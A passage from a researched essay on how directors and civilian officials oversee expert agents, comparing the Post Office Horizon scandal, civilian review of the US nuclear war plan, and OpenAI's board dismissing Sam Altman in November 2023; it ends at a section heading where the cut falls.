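| Known defects | Occasional anomalies, as in any large system | Two defects had given 76 branches wrong balances or transactions |
| Treatment of sub-postmasters | Training and support could improve | The company often failed to find the root cause of their problems |

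The inquiry heard that Vennells had asked colleagues for a milder word than "bugs". Omitting "so far" mattered at least as much, because Second Sight had completed only four case reviews. If a software fault lay behind one complaint in ten, a random sample of four would include no such complaint about two times in three.

The report ran to 24 pages with its appendices and had no executive summary. A careful lay reader could have followed its account of serious difficulty in getting data from the Post Office, and of investigators who concentrated on recovering money without first establishing why it seemed to be missing.

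Crichton wrote a four-page paper for the board meeting on July 16. Its first page listed the concerns that people had gone to prison, that Horizon had had some defects, and that some convictions might be unsafe. The outside directors had met beforehand and were angry about how the company had managed the review and blamed Crichton for it. She was kept out of the meeting while the board discussed her paper. According to the minutes, criticism of management took up most of the discussion.

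At this meeting, the directors lacked one very important fact, which Crichton knew, but their papers already contained enough to justify stopping every prosecution until someone had investigated. Neither that missing fact nor a lack of skill fully explains what happened. Dawson and Steward blame a habit of treating Horizon and the prosecutions as operational matters for the executives. The board was busy with funding, its commercial survival and its recent separation from Royal Mail.

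The same habit appears in the list of main risks that managers gave the audit and risk committee that November. The top item was "allegations relating to the integrity of the Horizon system". A paper for the board said these could damage partnerships and public confidence if they were "not contained". The directors therefore saw the allegations ranked as the company's biggest risk, but presented as a threat to its reputation. Nothing in the paper suggested that the Post Office might have been convicting innocent people for years.

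### Advice that stayed with the lawyers

The missing fact concerned Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had supported prosecutions. On July 3, 2013, Cartwright King, the Post Office's outside criminal lawyers, warned Crichton that one of their barristers, Simon Clarke, would call Jenkins an unsafe witness in written advice. If Clarke was right, past convictions were in doubt even if the software worked properly.

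Crichton did not mention the advice in her paper for July 16, and she was not in the room, so directors could not ask her about it. The executives never shared it with the board, even though it undermined the assurances that directors were still receiving. Dawson and Steward found several cases in which outside lawyers advised the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, and the advice went no further. They attribute this mainly to departments working in isolation.

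Legal privilege can make such isolation look proper. It allows a client to withhold confidential legal advice from opponents and the courts. At the Post Office, the client was the company, and the directors were responsible for its affairs, so privilege gave no good reason to keep the advice from them. But lawyers do have a reason to limit copies, since a widely circulated document is more likely to leak or lose its protection. A general counsel can therefore withhold bad news from directors while appearing to exercise ordinary professional caution. Weber's warning about official secrets applies here, because secrecy meant for opponents also kept information from the board, whether or not anyone intended it to.

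Legal privilege also affected the owner's documents. UK Government Investments (UKGI), which looks after the state's shareholding, later examined its own part in the affair to draw lessons about corporate governance. Its *Preliminary Internal Review Into The Post Office and The Horizon IT System* (2021) was meant only for UKGI's use and included terms to preserve the Post Office's privilege.

The Post Office had its past prosecutions checked by Cartwright King, which had acted in some of the cases. Crichton saw the conflict and arranged for a senior barrister from outside the company, Brian Altman, to review the process. His opinion went through the same office as Cartwright King's. Altman knew that Jenkins was a tainted witness, but neither he nor the general counsel explained this to the board in a way that it fully understood.

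In November 2013 Crichton's successor, Chris Aujard, recommended to the audit and risk committee that the Post Office stop prosecuting people itself. Aujard knew about Clarke's advice, which was the strongest argument for stopping, but the outside directors apparently did not. Thinking about costs and deterrence, they disagreed with him. Vennells changed or reversed the recommendation during the discussion, and the decision was put off until February.

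Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as enemies and thats what they became* reports that in January 2014 Aujard also received a draft report criticising the company's security department. Ron Warmington, a director of Second Sight, wrote it at the request of Crichton, who wanted to understand the department because she had recently taken it over.

### What the directors say, and what they could have seen

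Vennells admitted mistakes but told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting" and had no sense of any conspiracy, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. She also said that in 2013 people did not tell her key information, or not in a way she could understand. The outside directors say that they knew almost nothing about Second Sight's work until July 1. Some had not known that the Post Office brought its own prosecutions.

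Much of this is convincing. Nobody gave the board Coyne's findings or Clarke's advice, and even the reassurance it received about the audits left out what EY had found. The courts had also convicted hundreds of people, which an ordinary person would reasonably take as a sign that the evidence was good. A director who doubted Horizon in 2010 would have had to suspect that her managers, a large technology company and the courts were all mistaken.

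The criticism is that she also had reasons to suspect it. Sub-postmasters had complained almost from the start. The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* had been reporting on them since May 2009, and more and more members of Parliament were raising their constituents' cases. Owen did what an outside director should do when he brought *Private Eye*'s reports to the board. But the directors then accepted an answer from the managers those reports accused, much as Boeing's directors did after the first crash.

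The defence is therefore reasonably good up to 2012 and poor after July 8, 2013. By then the directors had a report from reviewers the company had hired, and a paper in which their own lawyer raised the possibility of unsafe convictions. They only had to decide whether to keep prosecuting people while nobody could be sure whether the software was faulty, and waiting would have done little harm compared with sending an innocent person to prison.

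Some critics suggested that the board should have included someone with experience of complex technology. Dawson and Steward doubt this, arguing that such a director might know the wrong part of a large field and that a board can instead commission a specialist who reports directly to it. They add that the Post Office obtained plenty of expert advice and didn't know what to do with it. That explanation fits 2013 well but is less convincing for 2012, when a director who had run software projects might have asked for Fujitsu's list of known faults instead of an audit opinion.

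Dawson and Steward chose which three episodes to examine and did not set out to establish facts, so their report is weaker evidence than a finding by the inquiry. The Post Office Project also complains in *Governance?* (2024) that Dawson and Steward mostly would not say which of the many failures were serious when the inquiry's barrister pressed them.

The inquiry has not yet published its conclusions about the board. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the five remaining volumes would appear together and were "some months away". He had sent warnings to the people he intends to criticise in two of the volumes, and they can reply before he finalises the text. Rowe reports that the police are concentrating on 15 suspects and are waiting to assess the report before they set out their timetable. Some of those who say they were misinformed may turn out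 to have known more, or less, than the evidence now suggests.

### The software in court

In 2009 a group of sub-postmasters formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. About 555 claimants, led by Alan Bates, eventually sued the Post Office together. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser gave two main judgments, one on their contracts and one, known as the Horizon Issues judgment, on the software. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, he accepted the claimants' main contentions "without reservation". He found that Horizon could not be relied on in the way the Post Office had claimed for nearly twenty years.

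Courts had been convicting sub-postmasters since 2000, so they are not simply better than boards at this. One criminal trial included what a Post Office lawyer called "an unprecedented attack on the Horizon system", and it ended in a conviction for theft. The lawyer told colleagues he hoped this would discourage other defendants from challenging Horizon. Having an independent expert was not enough either, because Coyne had been one in 2004.

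The number of sub-postmasters reporting losses made a large difference. One sub-postmaster with an unexplained loss of £20,000 looks like a thief or a careless bookkeeper, and can't afford months of technical analysis. When hundreds of people who have never met describe similar losses, a fault in the system becomes a much more likely explanation, and they can share the cost of looking for it.

The claimants also had access to evidence that the board had never examined. Each side called a computer expert, and both could use Fujitsu's internal logs of known errors, which had been disclosed for the case. A judge without a programmer's training can't check the code of a national accounting system, but he can read an entry in which the supplier's engineers recorded a fault. He can then ask each expert what the fault meant for a branch's accounts, and notice if one has no good answer. The claimants'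 expert had a strong incentive to find the entries that hurt the Post Office, and the other expert to explain them away. Economists recommend this kind of contest between informants with opposed interests to a listener who can't judge the matter alone. The case also provided the access to files and the sworn questioning that Weber had wanted for parliament.

The Post Office also had less control over the court case than over Second Sight's investigation. Its managers could describe Second Sight's findings to the board in their own words, and they discussed ending the firm's work early. In court, they could not choose which findings the judge heard about, dismiss him, or replace the question before him with a more comfortable one. He had to decide whether errors in Horizon could produce false shortfalls in branches, even if the system worked well most of the time.

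The directors could have had part of this years earlier by paying an expert chosen by the sub-postmasters to read Fujitsu's logs and report to the board, with Fujitsu's engineers present to reply. The expert could not have compelled witnesses as a court can, but the board's difficulty in 2012 was that nobody with a reason to find faults had been allowed to look for them.

Even the trial seems to have worked less well on questions that nobody had much reason to contest. Fujitsu supplied a new version of Horizon in 2017, after the claimants had organised over losses under the older ones. The Horizon Issues judgment described the new version as "far more robust than Horizon in earlier times", and Williams began his inquiry on that assumption. He has since heard evidence on behalf of Fujitsu and from sub-postmasters who use the system, and now says the assumption may no longer be wholly justified.

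## Civilian review of the United States nuclear war plan

From 1960 until the mid-1980s, American civilian officials approved nuclear war plans that often departed from their instructions, and for much of that time they did not know it. The officers who write the plan are under the defence secretary's command, so he should not need a lawsuit to see it, as the sub-postmasters' expert did to read Fujitsu's error logs. The civilians learned of the departures when analysts in the defence secretary's own office obtained the targeting data.

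### From twenty pages to a war plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) set out which targets American forces would attack in a nuclear war, with which weapons and when. *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's auditor, describes how the Defense Department produced the plan. The president issued a broad directive. The defence secretary's office turned it into fewer than 20 pages of guidance on the attacks the president should be able to choose from. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, expanded the guidance to about 250 pages and specified how much damage the attacks should do. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, based near Omaha, Nebraska, then chose the targets, assigned the weapons, and worked out routes and timings. Developing a plan took about 18 months.

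When the plan was ready, the planners briefed the chairman and asked for his approval. Civilians in the defence secretary's office received a summary, which they were supposed to check against the guidance. They could learn from the summary that the plan had an option for sparing cities, but probably not whether a bomb aimed at an airfield near a city would destroy the city anyway. The auditors also could not verify that the process worked as officials described it, because they had no access to the policy documents or the details of the plan.

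### The first plan

Before 1960, several commanders planned their own nuclear strikes and often chose the same targets. In August of that year President Eisenhower approved a single plan, and General Thomas Power took charge of writing it. Power already led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the air force's nuclear bombers and missiles. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified records, recounts how SAC won the job. The air force argued that the planners would need large computers, which SAC had, and the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, apparently gave this argument a lot of weight. In October navy investigators concluded that SAC used computers for less than 5% of its targeting work. By then Power's staff had started, and an exaggerated claim about computers had helped SAC gain control of the technical knowledge behind the plan.

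The other services had their own experts and disliked the result. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, objected that the planners counted only damage from blast and ignored fire and radiation. They also assumed that a weapon that missed its target did no damage, although, as Burke put it, "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, reportedly asked Power whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China was not fighting, a question that required no technical knowledge. Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan".

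Estimates of how many people the plan would have killed vary widely. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives an estimate of 104 million Chinese deaths. The historian Fred Kaplan, who saw Burke's papers, put the total for a full attack at 285 million. Burr advises caution with the planners' estimates because they left out most of the deaths from fire.

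Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha with two assistants. The planners cooperated only because he carried a letter from the president that gave him nearly as much authority as the defence secretary. Kistiakowsky concluded that the planners' methods might well be producing "overkill" and creating a demand for unneeded weapons. He still thought the plan was the best that could be expected and should go into effect. Rejecting it would have meant returning to the commanders' separate plans, and Eisenhower had only two months left in office.

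Gates and the Joint Chiefs flew to Omaha for briefings on December 1, 1960. According to a 1961 briefing paper, they approved the plan the next day, though Burr dates the Chiefs' decision about a week later. Eisenhower told his naval aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him. On January 20, 1961, as he was leaving his post, Gates sent Kistiakowsky's report to the Chiefs and the planners for comment. Rival experts had told the civilians much of what was wrong with the plan before it took effect, but nobody had prepared another, and the people who might have ordered one were about to leave office.

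### What McNamara and Kennedy learned from briefings

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, went to Omaha two weeks after taking office. The navy's representative there reported that McNamara asked penetrating questions about probabilities but knew little about the effects of weapons. McNamara asked how many bombs the planners would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three of 80 kilotons each, which together have about 11 times the power of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

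The planners wanted a 90% probability of severe damage to a target. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, explained that lowering this to 70% would halve the forces required, and raising it to 99% would double them. Simple probability gives nearly the same answer. If two weapons leave a target with a 10% chance of escaping severe damage, four leave it with a 1% chance, and one leaves it with a chance of about 32%. Although the 90% looked like a technical standard, it went a long way towards fixing the size of the arsenal and the number of dead, so a defence secretary who left it to the specialists was giving them a large part of his own job.

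The planners also assigned several weapons to the same target in case some failed to arrive. If each weapon has a 60% chance of arriving, sending four gives a 97% chance that at least one will arrive, but on average 2.4 will. McNamara saw this and worried that the extra explosions would cause "fantastic" levels of fallout.

On September 13, 1961, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed President Kennedy on the nuclear war plan. The text of his briefing survives as *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961). The planners had narrowed more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations, which they could cover with 1,060 aim points, so no president could have reviewed the list himself.

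Kennedy heard that the plan had 14 options, which differed in preparation time and therefore in how much of the force would be ready. Under the first, the United States would immediately launch the forces that were ready, with 1,685 weapons. Under the last, it would have at least 14 hours to prepare and would launch its entire force, with 3,267 weapons. None of the options offered the president a different set of targets.

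Lemnitzer did tell Kennedy that he could strike first or retaliate, spare most targets in Soviet satellite states, or rule out direct attacks on cities. But he also warned that executing only part of the plan involved "grave risks", because the planners had designed it to be carried out as a whole. The paper gave Kennedy no way to judge how grave those risks were.

Kennedy's staff had begun to look for an alternative. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum written six days before the briefing, summarises a critique by Carl Kaysen, a civilian at the White House. Kaysen proposed replacing the opening attack with a small surprise strike on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. His proposal was also frightening, but it shows that a civilian with access could draft a second option.

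Even the president's access had limits. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes a 1962 memorandum by Kennedy's naval aide, who recalled Lemnitzer telling Kennedy that he could not carry out the plan without consulting the Defense Department. The aide wrote that, for this reason, certain information was not in the president's emergency briefcase. The published text omits what that information was.

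### Instructions and results

McNamara asked for alternatives to attacking cities, and the planners responded with five different strikes, which an insider later called "five choices for massive retaliation". The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* documents how the planners constructed them. According to the Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (2018), a 1964 Joint Staff review still included an option meant to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) follows the Nixon administration's search for smaller options, and *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) continues the story through the Reagan years.

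| What civilians asked for | What the planners produced |
|---|---|
| McNamara, early 1960s: alternatives to attacking cities | Five strikes, all of them very large |
| Nixon administration, 1974: a range of attacks from limited to major | No limited strikes in the 1976 plan |
| Carter, 1980: options to spare some targets and limit damage to cities | An option to spare cities that would in fact have destroyed them |
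| Reagan, 1981: options to hold back attacks on political and economic targets | Still no limited attacks, and no option that truly spared cities, when civilians checked in about 1986 |

Burr blames the planners' isolation in Nebraska and the lack of anyone assigned to check whether they followed the president's guidance. One participant quoted by the Naval Submarine League remembered that the planning staff and the civilians who wrote the guidance rarely exchanged ideas. Each president therefore signed a directive and heard that the plan now had more options, but had no one who could compare the plan with the directive.

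The planners could have truthfully reported that no weapon was aimed at a city even when several were aimed at the airfields and headquarters on its outskirts. Lemnitzer had pointed out in his 1961 briefing that many military targets lay close to cities, and that an attack on those alone would still kill many millions of people. A reviewer needed to see the aim points and the power of each weapon to find out what an option would do to a particular city, but presidents and defence secretaries received neither in a form they could use.

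### Miller's analysts

Franklin Miller, the director of strategic policy in the defence secretary's office, learned of such inconsistencies in the early 1980s but could do little about them for several years. By autumn 1986 he had assembled a group of analysts and gained access to targeting data that civilians had not been able to see before. They compared the data with the guidance and found no limited options and no option that would actually have spared cities.

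The civilian reviewers found that different commands were planning to attack the same targets, so American pilots in Europe would have risked their lives to reach places that others were already going to hit. The reviewers also met resistance over the plans for launching missiles during an enemy attack. The Omaha planners thought that civilians did not need to know how they would preserve this ability.

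With the support of Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger, Miller's group wrote guidance for an option that would truly spare cities and for a new set of limited attacks. Weinberger signed a new version of the secretary's guidance in October 1987, and his two successors revised much of it. In November 1989, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs began a major review of the whole targeting process, which ended in May 1991. The chairman's role was important because he wrote the detailed instructions that the planners followed.

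The reformers also had an ally in Omaha, General Lee Butler, the last head of SAC. National Security Archive's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Policy* (2011) summarises a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, in which several participants speak. The planners' very severe damage requirements had led them to argue that they did not have enough warheads. Butler was among those who concluded that "something was quite wrong here". Under Cheney the Pentagon lowered the requirements, thirty years after York had told McNamara about their consequences.

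Most of this account comes from participants. Burr relies on a chapter that Miller contributed to Butler's memoirs, and Miller and Butler both had some reason to present the reform as necessary and successful. Burr adds that the relevant documents remain classified. But the central claim, that the plans did not follow presidential guidance, fits the declassified records of the 1960s and 1970s well.

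### Separating the review from the end of the Cold War

The reforms of 1985–1988 came before the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe, so the collapse can't have caused the new options. The cause of the later cuts is much harder to determine, because the review under Cheney began in the month the Berlin Wall fell, and officials told GAO that it had taken events in Eastern Europe into account. They also said the review had significantly changed the guidance, but gave no details.

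Arms control was shrinking the arsenal at the same time. American missiles and bombers could carry 13,326 nuclear weapons in 1991. A treaty signed that July would eventually limit the United States to 6,000, although its counting rules make the two figures hard to compare. This reduction would have removed weapons from the plan even without a review.

Even complete records might not show how much of the reduction to credit to the reviewers. Suppose a plan assigns four weapons to each of 1,000 targets. The reviewers lower the damage requirement, which halves the weapons per target, and political change removes half the targets. The total falls from 4,000 weapons to 1,000. If the reviewers' change comes first, it removes 2,000 weapons and the political change removes 1,000. If the political change comes first, the shares are reversed. It is therefore easier to establish that the civilians regained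 control than to establish how many weapons this removed from the plan.

### The planners' case

The planners had a military reason for secrecy. Their bombers were to destroy the outer air defences and then fly through the gaps, which a Soviet commander who knew the routes and times could have closed. This justified keeping the plan from the Soviet Union and limiting copies in Washington, but it did not justify withholding the plan from the secretary's own office.

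The planners' argument for simplicity was stronger. Lemnitzer told Kennedy that a Soviet attack would disrupt American communications and command so badly that too many options could cause confusion. Planners could not rework the plan quickly once the order had gone out, and many forces held back from the attack might not survive to be used later. Soviet leaders under attack might also be unable to tell a limited strike from a full one. Some of these points were good, and a civilian who wanted more options had to answer them all.

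In 1960 the planners could also say that they had done much of what Eisenhower wanted. He had approved a combination of military and urban targets, accepted at least a 75% assurance of delivering a weapon to each, and insisted on a simultaneous first strike. In GBH's *Interview with Gerry Miller, 1986* (1986), Admiral Miller hints that Eisenhower could have done more to impose limits. He also insists that even the early plans contained options beyond massive strikes. Planners had to turn broad guidance into aim points, and they erred towards too much destruction because they had to make sure that the attack achieved its objectives.

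This defence is much weaker for the 1980s. In his directive, Carter asked for options to spare targets and limit damage to cities, and it isn't reasonable to read that as permission to destroy them. If the planners thought a limited attack was impossible or foolish, they should have told the president and let him decide.

### Staff, access and time

Kistiakowsky had the skill to review the plan and a letter that gave him access, and he saw several of the main faults in one visit. He did not have time, because the president who had sent him was about to leave office. McNamara had years in office and understood probability, but he asked for new options and let the planners decide what counted as one. Miller had skill, access and time. According to NucleCast's *The Honorable Frank Miller*, he was in charge of American nuclear targeting policy from 1985 to 2001, so he could see whether successive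 plans followed the guidance.

His group only had to check whether the plan's aim points respected an instruction, such as sparing cities, which is a much smaller task than writing a rival war plan. A company's board could do something similar by writing down the conditions for releasing a product and employing a few specialists to check the raw test results against those conditions. The specialists would have to answer to the board, be able to get the results without management's permission, and stay long enough to check the next release.

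A staff of this kind does not make the principal an expert. Weinberger presumably could not have checked Miller's analysis any better than that of the planners in Omaha, so he now had to trust a second agent. But he could make each side respond to the other's arguments, as Weber's princes did with their councils, and both would be working from the same data.

Technical staff can still shape later decisions after a successful civilian review. The planners' successors at the new US Strategic Command studied what forces the country would need after further arms cuts. According to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001), their 1993 study largely determined the outcome of the government's Nuclear Posture Review the following year.

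## OpenAI's board up to November 2023

In November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer believed what he told them. The staff threatened to resign together and do similar work for another employer. Five days after the dismissal, Altman had his job back and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had lost their seats. The officers who wrote the American nuclear war plan could also frustrate the civilians above them, but they could not leave together to write war plans elsewhere.

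### Three insiders and three outsiders

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making company, and the nonprofit's board had final authority over both. The law professor David Schizer testified that a nonprofit has no owners and that its board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis, OpenAI's charter also gave directors the power to halt its attempt to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

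Schizer was answering questions from a lawyer for Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI in 2024. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* explains that Musk accused OpenAI of improperly becoming a for-profit business, and that a victory could help his own AI company. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The trial testimony is the best source on what the directors knew because it was given under oath, although lawyers for two competing businesses chose the questions.

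*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists the six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the best-known researchers in the field. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had once been Facebook's chief technology officer; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

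The board had technical expertise. Sutskever could judge OpenAI's research as well as almost anyone, and D'Angelo had run engineering teams. The board also roughly matched Fama and Jensen's advice to seat several managers who can report on one another. But the outside directors held only three of the six votes, so they could not dismiss Altman unless an insider joined them.

### What the outside directors say they were not told

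OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner says the board had no advance notice and that she learned of the release on Twitter. She must mean mainly the outside directors, since the other three directors were running the company. She made the claim in a 2024 interview with the TED AI Show, partly transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, where it is one example of Altman withholding information. In a later interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she says the episode shows how fast such companies make decisions under competitive pressure. The second explanation is milder, and both could be true.

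Her complaint about safety is more serious. *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left them almost no way to know how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She also says he did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

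One of the safety processes was a review by the deployment safety board (DSB), which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor. In 2023 Sutskever wrote a memo for the outside directors, and one section accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of the DSB. The dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a version of OpenAI's main model at the time. When a lawyer for OpenAI questioned Sutskever in a deposition on October 1, 2025, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew in 2023, but only from what Murati told him, and he had not asked Kwon. The memo is therefore poor evidence of what Altman did, though it is good evidence of what the directors heard about the DSB.

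GPT-4 was also deployed in India, reportedly without the DSB's approval. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a report on the 2026 trial, calls this one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. McCauley testified that Altman had not been forthcoming enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work.

OpenAI has answered these claims mostly in general terms. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis, responded to Toner's 2024 interview by citing the conclusion of a law firm's review, but Transformer notes that he did not address her specific claims. Toner says that whenever directors raised an incident with Altman, he had an innocuous-sounding explanation. According to a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, the directors pressed Altman after his dismissal to admit a pattern of deception, and he replied,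 "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine he did not recall saying this.

Almost all of this is information asymmetry. Directors don't need training in machine learning to understand whether a safety body has approved a product. The outside directors would have needed expertise to judge the quality of the DSB's reviews, but they never reached that step.

The directors could more easily check a claim about themselves, because they could ask one another. McCauley testified that Altman had falsely told another director that she wanted to remove Toner from the board. A director who can't verify a chief executive's statements about safety can still notice when he is wrong about things she does know, and trust him less on the rest. Toner described the grounds for dismissal similarly at the trial. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern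 involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

### Fifty-two pages of screenshots

In October 2023, two executives brought the board serious allegations against Altman, according to Toner's interview as recounted in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024). The outside directors then asked for evidence. Sutskever testified that D'Angelo probably made the request for screenshots, and that he himself wrote a 52-page memo in response. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a self-deleting email, because he feared leaks and thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear" if he knew of them. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

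The outside directors needed Sutskever, an insider, for evidence and for a fourth vote. But Fama and Jensen's arrangement had worked slowly. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. A manager who reports on his chief executive to a board that sides with the chief executive risks his job, so the outside directors heard from Sutskever only after several departures had changed the board's balance.

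Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots and several of the stories, and Sutskever said he "fully believed" her. The memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he could not recall discussing this with the directors. He had not spoken to several of the people it mentioned, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. He told OpenAI's lawyer he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

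The directors might have learned more from a few interviews than from another fifty pages, because a long file from one source can look stronger than it is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an executive has badly misread her chief executive. If she supplies twenty incidents, there is still close to a 20% chance that her whole account is wrong, because the same misreading could affect all of them. If three people independently reach the same view, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is under 1%.

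The directors did have some independent support from their own dealings with Altman, and Murati later stood by much of her account. In recorded testimony played at the trial, she said he had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her. Her testimony matters because Toner had complained in 2024 that some executives were playing down what they had told the board.

Toner was not a neutral judge of Altman either. In October 2023 she published an article that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, and she says Altman then tried to push her off the board. Sutskever, who remembered the article as praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. A month later she voted to dismiss Altman. This history is a reason to seek corroboration of her account, and McCauley and Murati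 gave some under oath.

Toner told SRF that the directors voted to dismiss Altman because they had concluded they could no longer trust him and were not getting the information they needed to do their job. They do not appear to have acted on their own technical judgement.

### Five days in November

The official announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave few details.

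| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 17 | Sutskever tells Altman on a video call that the board has dismissed him. Brockman loses the chair and resigns from the company. Murati becomes interim chief executive. |
| November 18 | Reports say that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wants Altman and Brockman back. |
| November 19 | Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaces Murati as interim chief executive. |
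| November 20 | Microsoft announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threaten to follow them. |
| November 22 | Altman and Brockman return to their jobs, without board seats. Taylor, the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo form the new board. |

The video call took place at noon without Brockman (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but learned of the dismissal only at the last minute, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*.

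Three days after Altman's dismissal, employees told the directors in a letter quoted by Fan and Nguyen that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". The employees said they would resign unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then stepped down. They also said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everybody. Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, was the first signatory, and Kwon was the third. Sutskever, the director who had compiled the evidence, also signed.

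People have explained the letter in very different ways. Toner told the TED AI Show that employees feared Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. In a November 2026 interview covered by Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), Altman said the support was not about him in particular and came from having brought together people who shared a mission. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

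Money may also have played a part. The Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup* puts the company's value at $86 billion. Suppose an engineer's shares are worth $1 million if OpenAI survives and nothing if most of her colleagues leave. If nobody else has signed, her signature achieves nothing and may annoy her new boss. If 600 others have signed, the company will collapse unless the board gives in, and her best hope of keeping the $1 million is that it does so quickly. She should then sign even if she believes the whole case against Altman, which most of the staff had not seen. The 670 signatures are therefore weak evidence of what employees thought about his honesty.

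The directors could still have refused to reinstate Altman. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in substance, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because the nonprofit existed to serve the public, not to preserve a business. But given Microsoft's offer, destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the work. The same people would have continued it at Microsoft, where the directors had no authority, and the board would have been left with the model weights and about thirty employees.

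Microsoft's offer also changed what would happen if the board said no, the most important factor in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Before Monday, an employee who resigned would have had to find another job, and the directors could reasonably have hoped that most would stay. The offer meant that employees could move to Microsoft together.

During the first weekend, the directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger might have supplied new leaders, but OpenAI's researchers would still have been free to leave. Toner was also under pressure from inside the company. According to Robison (2023), she said one of its lawyers had tried to intimidate her.

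### A review without a published report

Taylor and Summers, two of the three new directors, oversaw a review of the events by the law firm WilmerHale. According to Taylor's summary, quoted by Transformer, the firm concluded that the old board had not acted because it thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or because the company was moving too fast. Nor had it acted over the company's finances or over what OpenAI had told its investors, customers and business partners. The firm also found that the dismissal was unnecessary, according to The Decoder.

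The conclusion about the board's reasons conflicts less than it may seem with the former directors' statement that they dismissed Altman because they could not believe him. A board can lose confidence in a chief executive who misdescribes safety processes without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. The summary leaves open whether what Altman told the board was true, which is the most important question here.

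Outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached their view because the review offers only its conclusion, so they must rely on the trial testimony to judge whether Altman misled his directors. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not shared the report inside or outside the company. Techzine, citing the New Yorker, reports that the investigation ended without clear findings on Altman's integrity and that six people involved in it thought it was designed to limit transparency. Taylor, who helped oversee the review of Altman's dismissal, was also someone the employees' letter supporting Altman had requested by name as a new director. That does not make Taylor biased, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

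### Whether better evidence would have helped

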